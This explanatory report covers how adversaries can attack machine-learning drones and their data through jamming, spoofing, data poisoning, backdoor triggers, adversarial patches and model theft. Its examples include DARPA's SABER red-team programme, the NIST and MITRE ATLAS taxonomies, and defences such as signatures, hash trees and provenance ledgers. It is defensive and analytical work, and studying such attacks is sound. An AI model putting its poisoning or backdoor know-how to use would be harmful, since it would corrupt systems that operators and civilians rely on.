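# Securing the Data of Machine-Learning Aircraft in Electronic Warfare

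## What data the aircraft depends on and what electronic warfare does to it

A machine-learning aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that uses models learned from recordings, as well as programmers' rules, to recognise objects, classify radio signals or choose a route. It depends on two kinds of data. Training data are the recordings and labels from which engineers derive a model's parameters. Operational data are everything the aircraft loads, senses, receives, stores or sends during use. Electronic warfare is the use of electromagnetic energy, such as radio and radar, to sense, deceive or disrupt an opponent, and the protection of one's own systems against such attempts. It affects both kinds of data, because what an aircraft senses on one flight often becomes training data for the next model.

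Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence was set to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to see it all, so anyone who uses a collection that large has to trust most of it without seeing it.

### How a learned model gets onto an aircraft

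In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss define machine learning as storing information from a task or environment and using it to influence the system's later behaviour. Deep learning, the dominant form today, fits a very large set of equations, with random starting values, to observed data.

Suppose the model has to find trucks in aerial photographs. People first draw a box around every truck in many thousands of pictures and write the word beside it. These boxes and words are the labels. The model itself is a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, the model weights. A training program feeds in a picture, compares the output with the label, computes an error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It then does the same with the next picture, and goes through the whole collection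 many times. Write x for a picture, y for its label, f for the formula, w for the weights and N for the number of pictures. Training searches for the w that makes this average small:

(1/N) × Σ L( f(x; w), y )

Here L measures how far the output is from the label, and the sum runs over all the pictures. Nothing in the expression refers to trucks. Training adjusts the weights to fit whatever regularities the pictures and labels contain, and it fits wrong labels just as it fits right ones.

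Sheh and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a machine that learns to catch a ball by watching many throws. It learns to allow for air resistance without anyone describing it. On the Moon it would have to learn again, because it holds no separate number for gravity that an engineer could change. Similarly, a truck detector's weights contain no separate entry that an engineer could correct to account for a new truck.

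Before a flight, engineers test the model on pictures held back from training, convert it to a form the aircraft's small computer can run, and copy it on board. The weights normally stay fixed during flight. The computer runs the model on each new frame and produces a class, a position in the picture and a score.

The inputs eventually differ from the training data, for example when snow falls or the opponent buys different trucks. This is called data drift. Crews then bring recordings home, analysts label them, and engineers retrain the model, test it and load the new version. However, Sheh and colleagues warn that retraining an opaque model on objects it missed may teach it to recognize those objects without fixing the underlying fault. They add that it may cause new errors elsewhere, and that there is no sure way to find out whether either has happened.

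Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, write that the US Air Force's process for reprogramming electronic-warfare equipment could take months. That was tolerable while opposing radars and radios changed slowly, but they argue that Chinese equipment now changes too fast for the process to keep up.

### The data involved

Besides its models, an aircraft carries older kinds of files that people can read and edit. The most sensitive is often the emitter library, which describes known radars and radios so that software can compare received signals against it.

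| Data | Where it comes from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and thermal recordings | The aircraft's own sensors, earlier flights, other units | Finding objects in flight; training later models |
| Radio recordings | The aircraft's receiver, ground stations, other aircraft | Recognising radars and radios; training later models |
| Labels | Analysts, contractors, labelling software | Giving the right answer for each training recording |
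| Emitter library | Intelligence staff | Naming a received signal |
| Mission plan | The unit that flies the aircraft | Route, search area, rules for when the link fails |
| Model weights | The training process | Determining what the model does |
| Navigation signals | Satellites | Position and time |
| Link messages | Operators, other aircraft, the aircraft itself | Orders, reports, pictures |
| Flight logs | The aircraft's computers | Reconstructing the flight; choosing data for retraining |

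An adversary can reach this data at eight points, from the first recording to the wreckage of the aircraft, but can use radio at only some of them.

### Attack, protection and support

Armed forces divide electronic warfare into attack, protection and support. Under the American definitions summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), electronic attack degrades or denies an enemy's use of the electromagnetic spectrum, electronic protection keeps the spectrum open to friendly forces, and electronic support identifies and catalogues emissions. The Royal Australian Air Force describes support as searching for, intercepting, locating, recording and analysing radiated energy, and adds that attack and protection both require the information it produces. Support is therefore a natural source of radio recordings for a learned signal classifier. The opponent also collects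 recordings, including those of the aircraft's own emissions.

Jamming means transmitting energy that drowns out a wanted signal. In free space, the power a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance to the transmitter. An aircraft 50 kilometres from its own ground station and 5 kilometres from a jammer with the same transmitting power and the same kind of antenna therefore receives a hundred times as much power from the jammer as from the station. Jammers are not always hostile. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) describes a "dramatic increase" in jamming by British military and police units, driven mainly by the spread of drones and the need for defences against them.

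Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. In satellite navigation, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026), jamming overwhelms the receiver with noise until it can no longer fix its position, while spoofing supplies a stronger counterfeit signal from which it computes a wrong one. Software can easily notice jamming because the receiver stops producing positions, but a spoofed receiver keeps producing positions that can look normal.

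According to Lithuanian officials, Russian spoofing from Kaliningrad has pushed Ukrainian strike drones off course into NATO airspace. Livingstone reports that one of these drones exploded at a Latvian oil depot in May 2026. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) cites the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, who counted 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, up from three in early 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. Russia denies interfering with signals. Lithuania has an obvious stake in the matter, but it is also the government best placed to measure the spoofing. Such spoofing acts on the navigation receiver, and the error carries into any software that uses the receiver's output, whether or not the drone has a learned model.

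Interception means receiving a signal meant for somebody else. The listener does not need to transmit anything, so the aircraft's logs may hold no trace of the interception. Encryption hides a message's contents, but a listener can still detect the transmission and, with suitable antennas, find the transmitter's direction. That direction alone can be enough to guide a weapon. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) lists parts of a passive radar seeker that Russia has begun fitting to Geran-2 attack drones for use against Ukrainian radars and air defences. The seeker homes in on an opponent's transmissions.

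### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security divides the harm to data into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. An aircraft loses it when an opponent reads its emitter library and learns which radars the aircraft's side can recognise and which it has never recorded. Integrity means that nobody has altered or forged the data. Spoofing an aircraft's position violates it. Sheh and colleagues describe a drone that attaches false coordinates to everything it collects, so its owner files valid pictures under the wrong place. Availability means that authorised users can get the data when they need it. Jamming a link disrupts it, for example by delaying a report about a moving truck until the truck has gone.

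The American standard definition of cybersecurity, which Sheh and colleagues adopt, adds authentication (establishing who sent something) and nonrepudiation (being able to prove it afterwards). Both help protect the integrity of files and messages, to which a sender can attach a cryptographic signature. A truck or an enemy radar pulse carries no such signature, so the usual tool for protecting integrity does not work on much of what the aircraft senses.

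At the request of the Chief of Naval Operations, a National Academies committee studied autonomy and artificial intelligence in unmanned aircraft and produced *Enhancing Operational Effectiveness of U.S. Naval Forces in Highly Degraded Environments* (2022). Its task, set out in the National Academies' *Terms of Reference (Phase 2)* (2022), was to examine how naval forces could stay effective while an adversary works to "deny and degrade mission-critical data". The committee was to take one operational case, review its data needs and performance requirements, try candidate techniques on it, and recommend approaches to data science, networking and architecture. The committee's name, as the National Academies list it, goes beyond denial and includes the phrase "trusted, resilient data in the face of data warfare". The full study is classified, and the published volume is a public abridgement.

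### Where office security assumptions fail

Most security practices were developed for office computers, which an administrator can reach over the network, patch the same day and disconnect if they behave abnormally. Sheh and colleagues, writing about police and fire-service drones, find that these practices suit drones poorly even in peacetime. Drones operate outside the organisation's premises and contain several specialised computers that central IT staff cannot manage and often cannot upgrade. Where policy forbids unmanaged devices but the organisation needs drones anyway, people may simply ignore the new risks.

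War also disrupts the aircraft's network connection. Daniels, in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that American forces should presume poor or non-existent connectivity in most future operations. This is a planning assumption, not a measurement, but it is a sensible one for anyone designing security controls for a contested electromagnetic environment, where an opponent is actively jamming, imitating or listening to signals. A control that must contact a server before it works will fail there, probably when the aircraft most needs it.

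A reconnaissance aircraft's job is to observe the opponent, so the opponent can shape part of its input, whereas offices assume that most input comes from people with accounts. Hayhurst and colleagues quote a Chinese doctrine of deception, "hide the real and inject the false", and ask how anyone could train a machine to doubt its inputs and even its own training. One of their partial answers is to station specialists near the aircraft to check how it responded to changes in the signals around it. They concede that an opponent could learn to fool any standardised test for deception. Their article is an argument about readiness and reports no trial.

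A learned system also complicates the search for intruders, which relies on spotting unusual behaviour. Sheh and colleagues point out that staff find it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary error when a machine is known to act unexpectedly now and then.

Office equipment also mostly stays behind a locked door, while an aircraft may end its flight in the opponent's hands. In July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to a New York Times report relayed by Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running learned models,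 in the wreckage. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable after the explosion.

### One aircraft, one sortie

The Dunlin, an invented example, is a small fixed-wing reconnaissance drone with a camera, a thermal sensor, a radio receiver and satellite navigation. Its unit owns 30 of them and regards them as attritable, meaning cheap enough that it accepts losing some. Each carries two machine-learning models. An image detector with 25 million weights looks for vehicles in the camera and thermal images, and a signal classifier with 2 million weights sorts radio emissions by type. At one byte per weight, the two files total 27 megabytes.

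Before the flight, a technician connects a laptop to the aircraft and loads both models, an emitter library of 400 entries, the encryption keys for the radio link and the mission plan. The plan sets a route, a search area and a rule that, if it loses contact, the aircraft carries on for 40 minutes and then turns for home.

In flight, the sensors produce far more data than the link can carry. The compressed camera video runs at 8 megabits per second and the thermal video at 2, but the link carries 1 at best. The radio receiver produces even more, taking 20 million samples a second at 4 bytes each, or 288 gigabytes an hour, so the Dunlin keeps only short extracts of signals that its software marks as interesting. The models therefore run on board, and the aircraft sends down mostly their results. A typical report has 200 bytes of text (vehicle type, score, time, coordinates) and a 40-kilobyte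 picture.

An hour into the flight, the receiver picks up a radar that matches no entry in the library. One entry has the same frequency and pulse length, but that radar sends a pulse every 1.0 milliseconds and this one sends a pulse every 0.7. The signal classifier returns "search radar" with a middling score, and the aircraft saves a tenth of a second of the signal (8 megabytes) for the analysts. The signal may come from a known radar in a new mode, or from a transmitter that the opponent switched on so that the aircraft would record it.

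A jammer then disrupts the link, cutting the usable rate from 1 megabit per second to 1 kilobit per second. The text of a report still gets through in under two seconds, but its picture would take more than five minutes. Pictures therefore pile up in storage, and the operators have to act on just the word "truck" and a number.

Near the end of the search, a spoofer shifts the aircraft's satellite-derived position 800 metres east. The image detector is unaffected and correctly finds two trucks beside a barn. The Dunlin calculates their location from its own position and the camera angle, so it reports both 800 metres too far east, with high scores. The same false coordinates go into the flight log and onto the stored recordings.

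If the aircraft lands safely, the technician copies off the logs, the video and the radio extracts. Analysts label a selection, including the odd radar and the misplaced trucks, and engineers add it to the training data for the next version of the models. If the aircraft comes down on the opponent's side, the recordings, the library, the mission plan, the keys and the weights go down with it, and the other 29 Dunlins are still flying with the same weights.

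## Where an adversary can reach the data

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. An opponent facing a drone like the Dunlin may want to keep its own trucks from being reported, make the drone report trucks that do not exist, or read the emitter library. These goals are fairly easy to guess, but what the opponent can reach is harder to work out, because most of the data stays on the ground, and the people who can jam the aircraft's radio link are rarely the people who can break into the server that holds its training recordings.

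The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has published a diagram of the routes an adversary could take, with eight numbered points of attack. It appears in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's slides for prospective bidders. The SABER programme is assembling a red team, a group that plays the adversary, to attack learned systems under field conditions.

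### Eight points of attack

The diagram shows data moving from the sensors into storage, through model training, testing and packaging, and then to the computer that runs the model in the field.

| Point of attack | What the attacker must reach | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | The scene, or the airwaves, while sensors record future training data | Physical or electronic |
| 2. Sensors | The camera or receiver itself | Physical, electronic or cyber |
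| 3. Sensor feed | The connection that carries recordings to storage | Cyber, or electronic where it runs by radio |
| 4. Database | Stored recordings and labels | Cyber |
| 5. Model | The weights, or the software that trains and packages them | Cyber |
| 6. Inference feed | Live data on its way into a model in use | Electronic or cyber |
| 7. Probing | The model's outputs, or a copy of the model | Cyber, or physical after a capture |
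| 8. Triggers and patches | The scene in front of an aircraft in use | Physical, or electronic against a signal classifier |

An adversary can reach the same point by several routes. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether a team needed hackers to poison data. DARPA replied that cyber was one method and that there could be physical and electronic equivalents. The Dunlin's flight may be an example. If the opponent switched on the unlisted radar as bait, it placed a recording of its choosing in the training data from many kilometres away, without touching a computer.

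An attack on the environment and an attack with a patch can use the same object at different times. Suppose the opponent paints an odd pattern on the roofs of some trucks. If a Dunlin photographs the trucks and analysts add the pictures to the training data, the pattern has entered at point 1. If a Dunlin with a finished model flies over and the pattern makes its detector miss the trucks, the pattern is a patch, at point 8. A backdoor uses the pattern both times, because the model has to learn it in training and it has to appear again in flight.

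The two feeds differ mainly in how soon corrupted data does harm. Corrupting the inference feed does harm at once, but the sensor feed fills the archive, so the harm comes weeks later, after engineers have retrained the model. On the Dunlin, the pictures reach the detector over a short cable inside the airframe, which a jammer would struggle to affect. A cheaper drone that sent its video to a ground computer for recognition would expose its inference feed to anyone with a suitable transmitter.

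The database and the model sit on ordinary computers on the ground. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the formal solicitation for bids, gives the example of an intruder who alters the stored retraining data so that the new model performs worse in one particular environment. The model would still do well on test ranges, so it would pass the owner's acceptance tests.

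Probing does no damage by itself. It gives the attacker information about the model or its training data that makes the other attacks easier.

In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that security work had been "overly focused on the model" when the whole pipeline was exposed. The diagram, however, does not number the emitter library, the mission plan or the encryption keys, because SABER studies only attacks that act through learned components. An attacker can make the Dunlin misname a radar by editing one entry in its emitter library, or spoof the aircraft's position, without involving machine learning. A threat model for the whole aircraft has to include these items, and should probably start with the technician's laptop, which carries the models, the library, the keys and the plan.

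### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box according to how much the attacker knows about the model. The most widely used definitions are in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture (the form of its equations) and the settings the engineers chose for training. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption and explain that researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere between these two, and may, for example, know the architecture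 but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

DARPA uses a fourth term, "hidden-box" access. When a bidder asked whether the exercises would offer white-box, gray-box, black-box and "no box" access, DARPA answered that it would experiment with the first three and with hidden-box. The solicitation's table of definitions doesn't include the term, but given the bidder's question, it most likely means that the attacker cannot even query the model. NIST's definition of black-box is broad enough to include this case.

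Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000. But a truck driver looking up at a Dunlin drone cannot submit pictures to its classifier and read the scores. At most, the driver might notice the drone turn back to circle a decoy.

Keeping a model secret makes an attack less certain but does not rule it out, because an attacker who cannot query the target can still build a substitute. The attacker trains its own truck detector on similar pictures, uses its complete knowledge of that detector to design an attack, and then tries the attack on the real one. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between classes. According to research summarised in NIST's taxonomy, success depends on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

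### Four opponents

A jamming crew 30 kilometres away works entirely by radio. It can block the Dunlin's link, spoof its satellite position and transmit signals for the aircraft's receiver to record or misclassify. It cannot change a stored recording or a model weight, and it has almost no way to affect the camera image. The crew usually has hidden-box knowledge of the models, and transmitting reveals its position.

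Jamming can still make an attack on the model more damaging. Bastian's slides on the drone exercise show electronic warfare cutting off human control, after which the red team manipulates the sensor input to redirect the software, which is now flying alone. An operator watching pictures from a Dunlin can catch some of the detector's mistakes, but once the link fails, the aircraft continues for 40 minutes with nobody to overrule it.

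A network intruder can attack the database, the model files and the connections between them from another continent, starting years before a war. An intruder who copies the training data, weights and training settings gains white-box knowledge of the model. The main limitation is delay, because a change to the database has no effect until engineers retrain the model and a technician loads it. The intruder may not know when that happens or whether a reviewer removed the altered recordings.

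AI models can now do much of the intruder's work. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The institute said that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A closely watched military network should therefore be harder to break into, but a small labelling contractor's network may not be closely watched.

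An insider or supplier starts with legitimate access. Analysts who draw boxes around trucks can draw them wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over labels separately from control over the data. An opponent who paints a truck controls the picture but not the label, because an honest analyst will still write "truck". A dishonest analyst controls the label too. A few hundred incorrect boxes would probably go unnoticed in a collection the size of the Ukrainian drone video.

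Software suppliers can do more. NIST's taxonomy includes attackers who alter the learning algorithm's code, such as its random number generator, or the outside libraries it uses, which are often open source. NIST also warns that organisations increasingly build on models that somebody else has trained, which exposes them to whatever that supplier added. An engineer who starts the Dunlin's image detector from a downloaded model takes on this risk before collecting any pictures.

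An opponent who captures a Dunlin has its weights. Under NIST's general definitions, this is gray-box knowledge because the full training data stayed on the ground. For attacks on a finished model, however, NIST counts knowledge of the architecture and weights as white-box, and those are what an attacker needs to design a patch. The captor can also run the detector on its own computers as often as it likes. At ten pictures a second, 1,000 queries take less than two minutes. The resulting patch would perform about the same against the other 29 aircraft until their owner changed the weights.

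Real opponents would probably combine these roles. DARPA calls a sequence of steps that ends in such an effect an AI kill chain. Such a chain could begin with a jammer that helps to bring down a Dunlin, continue with technicians who read its weights, and end with soldiers laying printed sheets over trucks. The soldiers would not need to know anything about machine learning. In March 2025 Bastian said that no work had yet combined physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic attacks into such a chain.

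### The NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Two public catalogues help engineers check whether a threat model has missed a type of attack. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of learning, and what the attacker knows and controls. For models like the Dunlin's, which classify things rather than generate text, it lists three goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. These closely match the usual security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality. Privacy compromise includes theft of the model's weights as well as leaks about its training data.

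The taxonomy then lists six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code, and may be able to query the model. The sixth entry, "label limit", is really a restriction that marks attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the labels.

SABER's eight points fit this scheme reasonably well. Attacks through the environment, the sensor feed or the database give control of training data, while direct manipulation of the model gives control of its parameters. Attacks on the inference feed, and patches, give control of inputs in use. An attack on the sensors can give control of either training data or inputs in use, depending on whether the recordings go to the archive or straight to a working model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control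 of both training data and inputs in use. A defender can therefore stop a backdoor by keeping the pattern out of the training data or by preventing the opponent from showing it to the aircraft. Protecting the training data is the better option because the opponent controls the ground beneath the aircraft.

NIST's list of attacks includes energy-latency attacks, which are easy to overlook on an aircraft. They use inputs that make a model consume more power or time, and they need only black-box access. If such an attack slows recognition on a battery-powered drone with a small computer, the drone could pass a target before it finishes processing the picture. NIST classes these attacks as a loss of availability, alongside training-data attacks that make the whole model useless.

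NIST's categories describe attacks on learning and leave ordinary intrusions to other cybersecurity taxonomies, so they do not show how an adversary gets to the database. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, covers intrusion more fully in ATLAS, a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and countermeasures for systems that use AI. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, such as gaining initial access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025).

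That release also began to grade techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help a drone programme with a limited budget distinguish attacks shown only in a laboratory from those with stronger evidence.

ATLAS has grown quickly since then, mostly in other directions. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases. They emphasise language models and AI agents, and the first attack scenarios they prepared for rehearsal include malicious instructions to company chatbots. The 16 organisations they thank include five banks and no aircraft manufacturer. A drone engineer can use the ATLAS method and many of the steps it lists for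 breaking into a training pipeline, but is unlikely to find a painted truck or a false radar pulse covered in the same depth.

### SABER's exercises

SABER is meant to test which of these attacks work outside a laboratory. The solicitation sets out a single 24-month programme, which starts with four months of preparation. In the first exercise, in months 5 to 13, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, in months 14 to 22, it tries to make rotary-wing drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The last two months are for writing up.

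Each exercise has four experiments, each about a week long, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The later experiments add tools that the contractors have developed. The team can learn from what failed between experiments, so the exercise reflects how an opponent would behave in a long war better than a single test would.

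DARPA's solicitation bars the red team from receiving credentials, model weights or pre-installed sensor backdoors before an attack, so the team has to get into the database itself to alter it. This corrects a weakness in most earlier research, which assumed that the attacker already had the weights and could set every pixel of the input. A patch on a field also has to work despite glare, weather and changing view angles.

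The no-access rule seems to conflict with DARPA's promise to test white-box access. The FAQ partly resolves this by explaining that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, so that DARPA can measure how much the information helps. A team that starts without the model's weights may also steal them. But the rule represents outside attackers much better than insiders. A supplier could realistically install a backdoor in a sensor before delivery, and the rule excludes attackers who start with that kind of access.

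The exercises include the retraining loop. When a bidder asked whether the defending team would be guaranteed to train on data that the red team had poisoned, DARPA made no such guarantee but replied, "we will test poisoned data pipelines." Testing the pipeline is more informative than putting bad pictures directly into a training set, because some poisoned recordings will never reach the training set, either because analysts reject them or because engineers don't select them.

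Other limits affect how far the results apply to a Dunlin. The programme excludes attacks that disable a vehicle by bypassing its learned components, such as directly taking over the steering. It does not develop defences, although the red team will share feedback with the defenders. According to the solicitation, the drones are expected to carry only optical and thermal sensors, but the FAQ allows attacks on learned classifiers of radio signals if a drone's AI relies on such equipment. The Dunlin's image detector therefore resembles what SABER plans to test, but its signal classifier probably does not.

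### How SABER scores an attack

SABER's score for the red team, R, combines the harm an attack does with the time and money it takes:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P compares the target's performance under attack with its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ values are weights for the importance of each quantity, and they add up to 1. R is larger when the attack does more damage (smaller P), takes less time (smaller T) and costs less (smaller C).

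In Bastian's slides, P = N/B, where B is performance without interference and N is performance under attack. If a drone completes 80 per cent of its missions normally and 40 per cent under attack, P = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If T = 0.6, C = 0.4 and all three weights are one third, the sum in the brackets is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.5, and R = 2.

The slides define N as performance under attack, but their table for the drone exercise lists it as the mission failure rate. With the failure rate of 0.6, P would be 0.75 and R about 1.7. An attack that made every mission fail would give P = 1.25 and R = 1.3, so the red team's score would drop as its attack improved. The solicitation resolves the inconsistency by defining P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, a ratio between zero and one.

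DARPA wants R to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in the third month of each exercise, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth. With a baseline of 2, the final target is 2.8. The red team could exceed that target without doing any more harm to the drone, because R reaches 3 if P stays at 0.5 while T falls to 0.3 and C to 0.2.

With equal weights, an "attack" that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect also scores 3, since P is then 1 and the other terms are zero. DARPA can guard against this through its choice of weights, and the slides sketch a "feasibility boundary" that may serve the same purpose. DARPA's solicitation describes the metric as a way to explore trade-offs rather than to find one best attack, but an aircraft's owner would learn little from a published value of R without P. The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is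 confusing because 1/R gets smaller as the attack gets more effective.

### The evidence so far

Bastian's slides of March 2025 state that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, repeats the point. The solicitation is more cautious, describing earlier research as giving an upper bound on how well the attacks work and leaving open whether they reach it in practice. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

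DARPA had a reason to describe a gap, because it was justifying a new programme. Other governments could also have held demonstrations in secret. But NIST's survey, written for a different purpose, is consistent with DARPA's statement. Its examples of attacks with physical objects include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that hide a road sign from a classifier, both made by researchers. The successful attacks by real adversaries that it describes took place in civilian settings.

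Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without the mathematical optimisation common in research. An army hiding trucks would probably also begin with cheap methods such as nets and paint. It would have far fewer chances to try again than an online fraudster, and would often not learn whether a trick had worked.

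No SABER results had been published by early December 2026. DARPA had told bidders to expect a November 2025 start, but the first contracts came later. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* lists a contract awarded to BAE Systems after 51 bids, worth up to $3.9 million and running from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists one awarded to Lockheed Martin, also starting in February and worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

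If February 2026 was the first month, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise begins in March 2027. The red team may therefore already have results on ground vehicles, but should have none yet on drones. Outsiders may not see the results of either exercise, because DARPA describes SABER as a Secret-level programme and requires its approval before contractors publish anything. So the lack of published results is no evidence that the attacks failed.

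## Storing and sharing training data without losing control of it

After a Dunlin lands, its recordings pass from the technician's laptop to the unit's server, a central archive, the computers of the analysts who label them, and finally the computers that train the next model. An intruder who reaches any of these machines can read or change the recordings.

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on protecting such files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for any organisation that uses AI, including military contractors, and does not discuss aircraft. Most of its ten practices are ordinary computer security applied to training data, and it gives no measurements of how well they work.

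### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that software calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the size of the file, and changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different hash. It is designed to make constructing a second file with the same hash infeasible. If the laptop hashes each recording and the archive hashes it again on arrival, a mismatch shows that the file changed on the way, whether through tampering or a faulty disk.

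An intruder who can replace both the file and its stored hash will defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Only someone with the private key can create the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person who changes the data sign their revision, and using signature methods that should withstand quantum computers.

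A signature protects a recording only against changes made after signing. If the technician's laptop signs the files, malicious software on the laptop can alter a recording first, and the signature will still be valid. The Dunlin could sign each file in flight instead, but it would then carry a private key over territory where it may crash. An opponent who extracted the key could sign invented recordings. Each aircraft therefore needs its own key, and if an aircraft fails to return, the archive should stop accepting files signed with its key.

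### Finding one altered recording

An archive's owner can sign millions of files at once with a hash tree, which also helps locate the damage when a check fails. Suppose the archive holds eight recordings, and each hash is a number from 0 to 99 instead of 32 bytes. Two neighbouring hashes a and b are combined by taking the last two digits of 3a + 7b. The first two recordings have the hashes 12 and 45, and 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so the hash of their pair is 51. The same rule combines the four pair hashes into two, and those two into a single number called the root, which is the only one the owner signs.

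An intruder then alters the sixth recording, which changes its hash from 61 to 38.

| Level | Signed version | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 97 | 16 |
| Halves | 66, 57 | 66, 74 |
| Pairs | 51, 59, 08, 19 | 51, 59, 47, 19 |
| Recordings | 12, 45, 33, 80, 27, 61, 09, 56 | 12, 45, 33, 80, 27, 38, 09, 56 |

Before the next training run, software recalculates the tree from the files. The root is 16 instead of 97, so something has changed. The software then compares the new tree with a saved copy of the old one, working down from the root. The left half still gives 66, so the first four recordings are intact. On the right, the last pair still gives 19, but the pair before it gives 47 instead of 08. The fifth recording still has the hash 27, so the sixth must have changed. The intruder could also tamper with the saved copy, but its numbers would then no longer combine to the signed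 root.

The software must read every file to rebuild the tree, but each comparison after that rules out half of the remaining recordings. A tree for five million pictures has only 23 levels below the root. An engineer can also check one recording without the others. With the sixth recording and the numbers 27, 19 and 66, the engineer can calculate 08, then 57, then 97. Checking one picture out of five million this way takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

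The two-digit rule would be useless in practice, because an intruder could try about a hundred slightly different alterations and expect one of them to have the hash 61. A 32-byte hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

### Provenance records

The archive also needs provenance, a record of where each recording came from and every change made to it. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. One way to build it is to store each entry's hash in the next entry, so that changing an old entry invalidates every entry after it.

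For the Dunlin's picture of two trucks beside a barn, the entries might show which aircraft took it and who copied it off, cropped it, drew the boxes and approved them. Under the NSA's guidance, an archive that keeps a cropped, resized or flipped picture records it as a new entry and documents the changes. Labels need the same protection because they are usually in a separate file, so an intruder can change "truck" to "barn" without changing the picture's hash.

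A ledger limits the damage a dishonest analyst can do, though it does not stop the analyst from adding wrong labels. Once somebody discovers the dishonesty, engineers can use the ledger to find everything that analyst labelled and every model trained on that data. Without the ledger, they might have to discard the whole collection.

### Keeping recordings secret

To keep intruders from reading recordings, which hashes and signatures don't prevent, the owner first classifies the data by sensitivity and gives people access only to what their work requires. Someone drawing boxes around trucks needs the pictures but not the coordinates or the radio extracts. An intruder who takes over that person's account therefore gets only the pictures.

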